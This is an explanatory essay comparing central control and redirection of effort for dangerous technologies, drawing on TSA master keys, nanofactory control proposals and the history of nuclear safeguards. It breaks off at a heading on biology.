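# Central control of dangerous technology and the redirection of creative effort: what each can and cannot prevent

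## What are the two strategies, and what harm are they meant to stop?

Central control and redirection are two ways for a society to keep a dangerous technology from doing harm. Under central control, one or a few authorities decide who may use the technology and enforce the decision by technical, physical or legal means. Redirection draws people's effort away from the hazard by making other work available, attractive or expected. The choice between them arises when a technology is too useful to abolish but too harmful to sell openly. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear materials and laboratory pathogens, and AI companies now face it over their most capable models.

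The luggage locks that many air travellers use are a small example of central control. The United States Transportation Security Administration (TSA) holds master keys to approved locks, so its screeners can look inside a bag without cutting anything. The owner can still lock the bag against everyone else. Control can also take the form of a service. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to buy a DNA synthesis machine.

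Redirection takes two forms, outlets and steering. An outlet is a permitted place for curious or skilled people to experiment, so that they have less reason to break a barrier. One example is a lockpicking club, where members practise on locks they own. Steering means moving researchers or research money from a dangerous line of work to a safer or protective one. Funders can do this quickly when they want to. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to applied computing, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some of the new work involved modelling nuclear explosions, so the case shows how steering operates but gives little evidence about whether it makes research safer.

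### Five routes to harm

A pharmacy that locks strong painkillers in a cabinet faces, on a small scale, all five ways a hazard can escape control.

A breach happens when someone without permission obtains or uses the controlled thing by defeating its protection, as when a burglar forces open a pharmacy's drug cabinet. Independent development happens when someone makes the thing without taking it from those who control it. For example, a chemist can make a similar drug in a garage, however good the pharmacy's lock is. A rogue insider abuses the access they have been given, like an assistant who has a key and steals a few tablets each week. Misuse by the controller would include the owner of the only pharmacy in town refusing to serve a family he has quarrelled with. An accident causes harm that nobody intended, such as when someone puts the wrong label on a bottle.

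Insiders deserve attention because better locks do not stop them from leaking secrets. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked twenty specialists how an outsider might get hold of the techniques behind advanced AI systems. The study lists 44 methods of attack. The specialists rated those that go through people, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting lax procedures, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. They also worried about employees who talk too freely at a conference or a party, more from carelessness than treachery. These are expert judgements, not counts of actual thefts.

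Misuse by the controller is a hard case for central control, which creates the position that makes such misuse possible. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter on nanotechnology policy, says that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". Bostrom retells the best-known example, that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about it. He and Albert Einstein later took his fears to President Roosevelt. The government responded by building the bomb and dropping it on two cities, though Szilard had argued for a demonstration over empty land. People still dispute whether the bombing was misuse, but the scientists who had raised the alarm no longer had much say in how the bomb was used.

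An accident, such as publishing a careless photograph, can also make a breach easy. According to Consumerist's *Leaked Photo Leads To 3-D Printed Copies Of TSA's Master Keys* (2015), the Washington Post ran a behind-the-scenes story about luggage in November 2014 that at first included a photograph of seven of the TSA's master keys. By September 2015, people were 3-D printing working copies.

### Who makes the attempt

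Attackers differ in what they want and how long they keep trying. A casual attacker takes what is unprotected and gives up at the first real obstacle, like a thief who tries car doors along a street. A curious attacker wants to solve the puzzle of getting in, or to gain status by solving it, and may have no use for what the barrier protects. A determined attacker is a person, group or state that keeps trying after ordinary barriers have stopped it.

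An ordinary lock is enough to stop casual attackers. A creative outlet best suits the curious, since it offers them the part they enjoy. Determined attackers are hard for either strategy to stop. Bostrom calls the most extreme of them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning people who would destroy a civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Punishment does not deter them, and an outlet probably wouldn't distract them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, though the rate is his guess.

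The classes overlap in practice, and a curious person can unintentionally help a determined one. Whoever published design files for the TSA keys may not have wanted to steal anything, but the files were then available to thieves who couldn't have made a key from a photograph.

States belong in a separate category because of what they can spend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank attackers by capacity on a five-level scale that RAND drew up in 2024. The top level is an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars, with the legal cover and intelligence services of a government behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that holding off attackers near that level could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and communication, some of which a company could not manage without government help.

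A state can also develop the technology itself. Spies inside the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union reach its first nuclear test in 1949, but Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, estimates that they sped it up by a year or two. Perfect secrecy would have delayed the test by only that long.

There are few states, however, and they respond to treaties, costs and neighbours. Bostrom thinks making a handful of powerful governments more peaceable would be difficult, but much easier than winning over nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a weapon. Across the many abandoned technologies he surveys, the reasons range from fear of the risks to cost and bureaucratic infighting, so the number is weak evidence for any particular method of persuasion.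 It is still evidence against the idea that every state able to build a weapon will do so.

### Scarce materials and copyable hazards

How much a single failure matters depends on what gets out. Some hazards need a scarce material. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. A thief who steals enough for one bomb can make only one, and the guards can count what is missing and look for it. Anyone else who wants a bomb has to obtain their own material.

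A copyable hazard is a danger held as information, so that one breach can supply everyone. The luggage keys are a harmless example. Within a year of the photograph, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) concluded in *TSA Master Keys* that "we must assume any adversary can open any TSA 'lock'". He told travellers to use a tamper-evident seal instead, which cannot keep a thief out but shows whether one has been in. Taking the picture down did not help. Laughlin (2019), in *How thieves can unlock your luggage using 3D-printed copies*, reported that investigators for the British consumer group Which? could potentially open almost any such lock with a printed key.

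In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) centred his warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics on this distinction. Nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale activity. He wrote of the newer technologies that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He also worried that some of their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-replicating machine or organism keeps multiplying after its maker has lost interest.

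Bostrom takes the idea to its extreme in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The authorities could not restrict the materials, because those are everywhere. They could try to keep the method secret, but employees would let it slip, spies would carry it abroad, and physicists in other countries would eventually discover it themselves. In his account, cities are destroyed whether or not the government acts wisely. The thought experiment shows how much of the world's safety from nuclear terrorism depends on the physical fact that nuclear weapons are hard to make, though it proves nothing about any real technology.

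Most real hazards combine information with resources or skills that are harder to copy, so Joy's sentence goes too far if it means that a file is always enough. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen recipe for training an AI system is of little use to someone without the necessary computers, data and engineers, although that person might sell it to someone who has them. A system of tens of thousands of lines of code is also harder to steal than a short idea, which can be passed on in conversation. Laboratory work often depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey.

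Access to a dangerous technology can also widen over time. Bostrom expects that a dangerous new method in biology might at first need special equipment and training, and only some years later come within reach of an average person. He advises against research into enriching uranium with lasers for a similar reason, because a cheaper and more compact process would reduce the scarcity that nuclear control depends on.

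### What each strategy changes

Risk analysts often write risk as the product threat × vulnerability × consequence. Willis and three co-authors at RAND defined these terms in 2005, and SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces their wording in *Risk (glossary)*. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a given target in a given way during a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage, and consequence is the size and type of the damage.

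Central control mainly reduces vulnerability by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds. An outlet reduces threat, because fewer people make the attempt. Steering acts earlier than either by changing what gets invented, or at least when. A technology that nobody has developed does not have to be guarded, and if a technology is delayed, protection against it may already exist when it arrives. Having the protection first is the aim of what Bostrom calls differential technological development.

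To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a thousand people a year try to get into a store and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, which gives ten breaches. A lock that halves the success rate cuts that to five. An outlet that draws away half of the people does the same, provided those who leave were as likely to succeed as those who stay. That condition seldom holds exactly. Breaches fall by more than half if the outlet attracts the most skilled people, and hardly at all if it attracts only dabblers. If the store holds something dangerous that can be copied, five breaches may do as much damage as ten, because the first one supplied everybody. The way the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts is a separate problem.

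Redirection may do little to reduce the risk from people bent on mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from an "easy nukes" kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate a civilisation. It might be one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving removes roughly a tenth to a twentieth of the danger. The estimate depends entirely on that assumption. It also concerns the people least open to persuasion, so it does not apply to curious people who break locks for fun.

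Multiplying the three terms to estimate risk has a flaw that matters for choosing between the strategies. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the formula adequate for floods and earthquakes but not for terrorism, because the terms are not independent and a choice that changes one can change the others. This happens to a small extent even with floods, since better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails. But a determined attacker, unlike an earthquake, may study the defenses before choosing a target.

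So tighter control can raise the demand for a way round it. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, made this argument about an imagined desktop factory that would build goods from individual atoms. If such a machine were withheld, they wrote, the unmet demand would virtually guarantee a black market and a motive for someone else to develop an unrestricted one. In Bostrom's story, the government bans university physics without saying why, and groups of idle doctoral students guess at the secret until some of them work it out and a few tell their friends to show off. Both examples are imaginary, and neither shows how large the effect would be. But the mechanism is fairly ordinary. When the United States classed encryption software as a munition, activists printed the algorithms in books and on T-shirts.

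Looser control, on the other hand, gives more people the means to do harm. If Bostrom's estimate of one in a million is anywhere near right, a group of a few hundred vetted specialists will probably include no members of the apocalyptic residual. Putting the same tool in every home would give it to thousands of them. Vetting can fail and specialists can change, but the difference in numbers is large enough that an argument about black markets does not settle the matter by itself.

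A society can use both strategies. Phoenix and Treder wanted strict control over what their factory could make and, within those limits, wide freedom for people to invent things with it. Bostrom would screen the staff of certain biology laboratories and also put more effort into detecting outbreaks early. The two strategies can conflict, because a creative outlet needs some freedom to experiment, which a nervous controller may not grant. The right balance depends on the case. A pharmacy can rely mostly on a locked cabinet, because stolen tablets run out. A formula doesn't run out, so its keeper has to think harder about who might want it and whether they could work it out at home.

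## How was the choice argued for molecular manufacturing?

Molecular manufacturing means building objects by putting molecules in chosen places under computer control. The argument about it centres on the nanofactory, an imagined tabletop machine that would turn simple chemicals and a design file into a finished product, such as a laptop or another nanofactory. A small group of engineers and writers has argued since the 1980s about how to control such a machine. Because none exists, they could plan security measures and outlets for creative effort before there was anything to steal.

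Most of the danger comes from nanofactories' ability to copy themselves. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who has studied the technology's risks since the early 2000s, said that a factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month, because thirty doublings turn one into slightly more than a billion. Someone who stole one nanofactory would soon have as many as they could supply with chemicals.

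K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny self-copying machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This fear, known as grey goo, later became less prominent. A nanofactory's working parts would be fixed in place and would stop when it was unplugged. Grey goo would have to move, protect itself and digest whatever it found, and someone would have to design these abilities deliberately. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the fear had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the less exotic danger that a very small plant could make new weapons quickly and cheaply.

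Forty years after Drexler's book, Ventura still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal in *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026). Structures built in the laboratory so far contain only a handful of atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, which can distinguish single atoms, to place carbon atoms on silicon two at a time at four degrees above absolute zero. One X-shaped pattern contained 18 atoms. In a separate test, single steps succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, so a four-step sequence that makes an eight-atom pattern would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Phoenix and Treder, relying on Drexler's later calculations, expected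 failure rates below one in a quadrillion.

### Sealed laboratories and approved designs

Drexler's book proposed sealed laboratories and limited assemblers. An assembler is a device that positions molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. The sealed laboratory would be the size of a thumb, with a workspace at its centre no wider than a human hair. A user would direct the assemblers inside by computer and could build anything there, even a dangerous replicator. Only information could leave the laboratory. Layers of sensors would surround the workspace, and anyone who punctured them would set off a charge that burned the contents.

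Drexler's sealed laboratories combined the two strategies, with the wall providing central control and the freedom inside providing an outlet for creative effort. But a weapon design is information, and it could leave the laboratory like any other result. The laboratories are therefore safe only while nobody outside has a machine that can build any design it is given. Limited assemblers were meant to make useful goods in the outside world without being able to make everything. This is at least coherent as engineering because, as Ventura points out, an assembler doesn't have to be universal and a factory doesn't have to reproduce itself, just as a semiconductor plant doesn't make semiconductor plants. Somebody would still need unlimited assemblers to build the sealed laboratories.

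Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002, and a year later they worked out a version for the home, a factory about the size of a microwave oven. The simplest safe design would hold a list of products that users could not add to. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they saw that someone might take the machine apart and reprogram the list.

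So the factory would be connected to a central controller and would need permission each time a user wanted to make something. Every approved design would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, and the factory would not build a design without one. A design could also carry conditions. For example, only doctors might be allowed to order certain medical tools, and only the inventor could make a product still under development. The factory would report its condition to the controller, and in the strictest version it would permanently disable itself if anyone disconnected it. If engineers found a flaw in one model, the controller could switch off every factory of that model remotely.

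Phoenix and Treder didn't want this to stifle invention, so they separated the design of products from the design of factories. Users would work with blocks a thousand atoms long on each side, several times smaller than a bacterium. A block could contain a motor or a computer, but not machinery for assembling molecules. The blocks would also be too big to assemble molecules themselves, so no arrangement of them could make a new nanofactory. Children could safely invent robots this way. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate, but they would have given one to any responsible adult, because they believed that even a malicious engineer could not bypass the factory's programming.

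A product made of harmless blocks can still be dangerous. A drone, for example, could carry a bomb. For such cases, the scheme relies on people and software to judge each design before release.

Tom Craver, in *Safer Molecular Manufacturing through Nanoblocks* (2006), proposed restricting factories to ready-made blocks. Someone who got past such a factory's software controls could assemble blocks in forbidden ways but couldn't make new kinds of block. They would still need a supply of existing blocks, which the authorities could monitor.

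Craver also proposed a supervised programme in which hackers could satisfy their curiosity. CRN had already worried about such people. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes its view that making and releasing a self-replicating thing is apparently "irresistible to a certain personality type", to judge by the number of computer viruses. He also cites the journalist Clive Thompson, who found in 2004 that skilled virus writers often published their code without releasing the virus, and that less skilled imitators then downloaded and released it. A programme like Craver's would have to prevent its members' results from leaking as well as satisfy them. It would also depend on members wanting to solve the puzzle more than they want the unrestricted machine.

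### The cost of one broken factory

In their conclusion, Phoenix and Treder wrote that the control structure could apparently "be made virtually unbreakable". Earlier in the same paper, they said that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products "could make an unrestricted, unsafe nanofactory, and distribute copies of it." The two statements are compatible, but the second makes the first very hard to achieve. A bank can tolerate some card fraud, but the nanofactory's controls would have to hold against everyone for as long as the machines were in use.

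Sound cryptography would stop a thief from forging the signature that approves a design. But this protects a factory only if its mechanism for checking signatures still works, and someone who altered that mechanism wouldn't need a forged signature. A library employee with access to the signing key could also approve a dangerous design for every factory at once.

Phoenix and Treder relied on the network connection for the rest. The factory would report an attempt to open it, and the police would arrest whoever had tried. That might work well against a curious teenager, but it works less well against a government that wants an unrestricted factory and controls its own police. The remote switch has a similar weakness, because it works only on factories that still respond to it. A modified factory would not, and if it and each of its copies made one copy a day, there would be about a thousand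 of them after ten days.

The plan to put factories in homes makes the problem worse, because it gives attackers as many factories as they want to study. Phoenix and Treder accepted this because they were more afraid of the black market and the rival project they expected if the factory were withheld. The rival project would be easier than the first because its builders would already know that such a factory could work. They could also leave out all the restrictions.

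Phoenix had argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that if governments or patent holders kept nanofactories from people who needed them, those people would have good reason to "steal, duplicate or 'crack'" the technology. Billions lacked simple products such as water filters and mosquito nets, which a nanofactory could make for almost nothing. The United States had just blocked an agreement on affordable medicines for poor countries, and he took this as a sign that rich countries might do the same with nanofactories. The machines would also be easy to hide. According to an overview on the website Nanotechnology Now, a black market serving ordinary citizens would supply criminals as well, and governments might respond with more repression.

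The argument is good against hoarding the technology but weaker for the controlled home factory. Handing out factories leaves fewer people wanting to break the lock on one, but gives those people more factories to practise on. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how hard the lock is to break. Phoenix and Treder's only support for its security was that the necessary techniques already protected smart cards and digital phones.

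They also needed one authority to run the system. Phoenix suggested that the safest course might be a single international development effort with tight technical controls, which would mean persuading leaders that the best plan was "giving up some control in order to retain some control". He expected the cost of a development programme to fall from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million within a decade, which many companies and countries could afford. In the Foresight Institute's *CRN issues call for global administration of MNT*, Treder estimated that a worldwide administration might take twenty years to set up and warned that the technology could arrive sooner. Phoenix had thought it could arrive in as little as ten years and had very little doubt that it would arrive within thirty. No nanofactory appeared within the ten years, and the thirty-year period ends in 2033.

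### Open, closed and leaky

In 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio, who favoured openness and disagreed with CRN although he belonged to one of its task forces, questioned the organisation by email. *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio 2006) reports that CRN regarded open-source design, in which anyone may study, change and share a product's plans, as the biggest intellectual-property question the technology raised. CRN thought businesses and security agencies would probably oppose open-source design, because businesses would want a monopoly and security agencies would dislike unrestricted manufacturing. It also thought unrestricted manufacturing would be easy to outlaw but much harder to prevent. Governments would have to stop private people everywhere from owning nanofactories, which CRN called "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive".

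Cascio expected controls on nanofactories to work like copy protection on films and software, which stops ordinary people from making a backup or a copy for a friend but does little to stop professional pirates from selling thousands of discs in the street. CRN replied that it was too early to dismiss all central regulation. It argued that a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm that some rules would be worth having despite their drawbacks, and it wanted a mixture of central rules and bottom-up arrangements.

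Cascio then argued that openness could itself protect people. He said that most experts considered open-source software more secure than secret code, and that the treatment for SARS had come directly from open access to the virus's genome. The SARS example is weaker than he suggested, because the shared genome quickly gave doctors diagnostic tests, but no drug proved effective in the 2003 outbreak. The software comparison is also limited, because a programmer who finds a flaw can send everyone a fix overnight, which is impossible for a weapon that has already gone off.

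CRN stopped treating the choice as one between two extremes. A completely open approach would seem to increase the danger from hobbyists and criminals. A completely closed one would probably prevent some disasters, such as a hobbyist releasing grey goo, but only if nobody in power was "insanely stupid", which CRN didn't think anyone could count on. CRN was most critical of the partly closed approach, in which open-source work is a crime but bootleg factories are available anyway. Criminals and rebellious hobbyists would then have the machines, while people who might have designed defences would obey the law and not do that work. CRN said that openness would probably not add much danger compared with this, and would certainly improve society's ability to respond.

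Cascio had reached much the same view, although he started from the case for openness. In a set of scenarios quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology*, he called a world of widely shared tools "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". He leaned towards the heaven outcome, but he admitted that humanity wouldn't last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could blow up the planet. He also thought that if a closed project leaked more readily to determined wrongdoers than to those who might defend against them, it would carry the risks of openness without its benefits.

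This is a problem for the controlled factory proposed in 2003. As long as its security holds, the factory provides most of what CRN wanted, with cheap goods for everyone and room for inventors. One successful breach would create the partly closed world that CRN thought so bad, with approved factories in law-abiding homes and unrestricted ones elsewhere.

CRN went further and said that even a thousand people or groups with access would create a substantial danger of disastrous abuse, and that a million or a billion might not be very much worse. This seems to understate the danger of a billion. If Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual is right, a thousand owners would probably include none of its members, while a billion would include at least a thousand. CRN's remark makes more sense as a warning that a small number of owners would have everyone else at their mercy.

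Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who later co-wrote the paper by Cowie and colleagues, took a different position in the same year. He would have banned the most dangerous kinds of machine and regulated the rest according to risk, much as governments let anyone buy a highway flare but restrict plastic explosive to specialists. He also wanted permitted replicators to be unable to survive in the wild. They could, for instance, depend on instructions broadcast from outside and on an ingredient that nature doesn't supply. These limits protect well against accidents but less well against someone who deliberately builds a machine without them, and Freitas conceded that people could build dangerous versions whether or not safe ones existed.

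### Phoenix changes his mind

By 2014 Phoenix had reversed his position. He explained why to Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who was helping to investigate the technology for possible philanthropic funding. According to GiveWell's notes of the conversation, a government might build the technology in a secret programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. Alternatively, it might be built piece by piece by a public community of "makers", hobbyists and academics who loosely cooperate or compete. Phoenix now thought the makers were safer because their work would have no military component, would be gradual enough for society to adjust, and would be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead.

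He thought a lead would be dangerous because attacking with weapons from a nanofactory would be much easier than defending against them. A country that expected its rival to get a nanofactory first might therefore strike before the rival was ready. He said a secret programme might take as little as ten years. He thought outsiders might not notice it, because the physicists and chemists it needed would not have to be so famous that their silence would attract attention.

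Phoenix's model for the public route was RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to design a machine that could print all its own plastic parts. Phoenix suggested paying a few scientists and their graduate students to design cheap kits of tools and projects for hobby groups. He thought that, with a well-planned start, makers had a reasonable chance of building objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, using tools that did not yet multiply exponentially. A full nanofactory would take more money and coordination than makers had, which he saw as one attraction of this route because it gave everyone else time to prepare.

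This is an unusual kind of steering, because Phoenix wanted to move the technology's development from soldiers to hobbyists rather than move people away from it. His reasons concern arms races much more than burglars or hackers, and they don't answer CRN's old worry about irresponsible amateurs. He still thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually, and if attack is easier than defence, public development that ends with everyone having a nanofactory is frightening. He seems to have known this. Before anyone funded the hobbyists, he wanted a group of experts to check whether a secret programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous for hobbyists to develop at all.

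Neither of his routes matches the work of Cowie and colleagues. Their paper has more than forty authors, all at a company in Ottawa, and they published their method. CRN told Cascio in 2006 that a competent hobbyist might manage some of the work at liquid-nitrogen temperature, but probably not in a garage if it needed a vacuum and liquid helium. The Ottawa microscope runs at liquid-helium temperature, so for now a hobbyist could not easily repeat the company's work. That doesn't rule out makers, because Phoenix expected them to start instead with DNA that folds itself into shape.

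## What does central control need in order to work?

Nobody can test controls on a technology that doesn't exist yet, but governments have been trying to control nuclear weapons since 1945. Their record suggests that central control depends on five conditions. There must be a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine, skill or service that every user needs and that someone can monitor or withhold. Few people should hold the technology, and using it should leave signs that outsiders can detect. Independent development has to be slow, so the controller has time to respond to a rival project. The controller must also be able to revoke access it has granted. Nuclear weapons meet most of these conditions fairly well, but biology meets hardly any.

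### Why nuclear weapons are easier to control than most things

The chokepoint for nuclear weapons is the explosive material. Every weapon in any country's arsenal relies on highly enriched uranium, plutonium or both. Uranium ore is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of the uranium in it is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The rest is chemically almost identical and only slightly heavier, so increasing the share of uranium-235, known as enrichment, takes a large plant full of precise machinery. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it, and the operator then has to extract it from spent fuel radioactive enough to kill an unprotected worker.

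Few countries hold weapons-usable nuclear material. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of it, compared with more than fifty in the early 1990s. The material is also hard to produce or use in complete secrecy. An enrichment plant needs special equipment from a small number of suppliers, and its work leaves traces that settle as dust. Seismometers around the world detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

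Developing a nuclear weapon independently is slow even for a government. The Manhattan Project took about three years and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Pakistan started its programme in 1972 and probably couldn't have built a bomb before the mid-1980s. These delays give other countries time to act. In the mid-1970s South Korea was working towards a weapon and planned to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States found out and threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

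Revoking access has been much harder. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 India used plutonium from that reactor in a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept running the reactor until 2010. A supplier can stop sending fuel and spare parts, but it can't make a buyer give back plutonium. By contrast, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a customer at once.

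### Accounting and inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its authority comes largely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

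Nuclear accounting works like stocktaking in a shop. The operator of a plant records what was there at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a fresh measurement:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store begins with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If the staff can find only 89.5, they have to explain the missing half-kilogram, which might have been stolen or might be a weighing error. The gap should be zero for things that staff can count, such as sealed fuel rods, but it seldom is for powders and liquids, which stick to pipes and are hard to measure exactly. A plant that processed eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

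Inspectors therefore don't rely on the books alone. They also take their own measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. But these methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors visit its declared facilities while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they visited. They discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. For example, inspectors can wipe surfaces in buildings that a government has not declared and test the dust for enriched uranium.

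Inspectors also can't force anyone to act on what they find. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Nuclear control has mostly consisted of states with the weapons keeping others from getting them, and the strongest states accept the least scrutiny. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers nuclear controls as a model for AI and concludes that non-proliferation, combined with norms about use, is the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for governing a powerful military technology. But IAEA monitoring applies mainly to regional powers, and great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. The paper also finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

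### The forecasts and the record

In a debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have nuclear capability by the end of 1964. As president in 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, he feared there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975. The novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow predicted in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

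Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to control, since some countries felt safe under American protection and others never wanted the bomb. The forecasts may also have been poor, since they tended to assume that every country that could build a bomb would. But the chokepoint probably helped even where governments changed their minds for other reasons, because it gave them years to reconsider.

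The Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would be next to get nuclear weapons, tested how much protection came from secrecy about design. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from published information alone. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts sent back the probable result. The physicists rejected the easier of two basic designs partly because it wouldn't have shown what they could do.

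The physicists finished in late 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged that their design would probably have worked. So secrecy about design was already weak protection two decades after Hiroshima. The physicists did have unusual help with tests, which a real country would have had to carry out itself. The laboratory also left out the need to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, the step that has held up most would-be nuclear powers.

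The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed that knowledge could also weaken the chokepoint itself. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of the firms that supplied their parts. This insider leak gave Pakistan a much shorter route to its own enriched uranium. From the 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that included a workshop in Malaysia and traders in Dubai.

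In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

Several customers could use copies of the same drawing, but each still had to buy thousands of precise parts and get them to work together. Libya still had many of its parts in crates when it gave up its program, and it never had a working plant. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 and took almost twenty years to start enriching uranium on any scale. The need for physical equipment slowed the buyers and gave intelligence agencies something to find. But the network had been selling for well over a decade before anyone closed it down.

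### What the incident figures can show

Smaller losses happen often. States report them to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to NEI Magazine. The IAEA considers 359 of them, about 8 per cent, to be definitely or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. It thinks 3,147 had no such connection and cannot tell about the other 1,120.

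Few of these incidents involve anything that could go into a nuclear bomb. Most thefts and losses are of radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves may want for resale or scrap, as Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains. Between 1993 and 2018 the IAEA (2019) recorded 12 trafficking incidents involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. A few seizures were of kilograms, but most were of grams. Many of the traffickers were amateurs hoping to make money.

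The database also records 730 thefts or attempted thefts. About 400 of these, or roughly a dozen a year, happened during authorised transport. The IAEA estimates that there are now some 20 million shipments a year, so fewer than one in a million ends in a reported theft. However, the authorities have not recovered the material in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases.

The number of reports to the IAEA is a poor guide to whether security is improving. It rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. Only three of the 147 were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Better detectors can also raise the number even when no more material is going missing.

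The database's main limitation is that it includes only incidents that someone noticed. The IAEA does not know how many illicit sales have succeeded, and in some cases the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger unsecured stockpile. The figures make a flourishing market in bomb material seem unlikely, but they cannot rule out one serious theft. Past counts are also not enough to determine whether such failures can stay rare when many people keep trying.

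### Biology as the harder case

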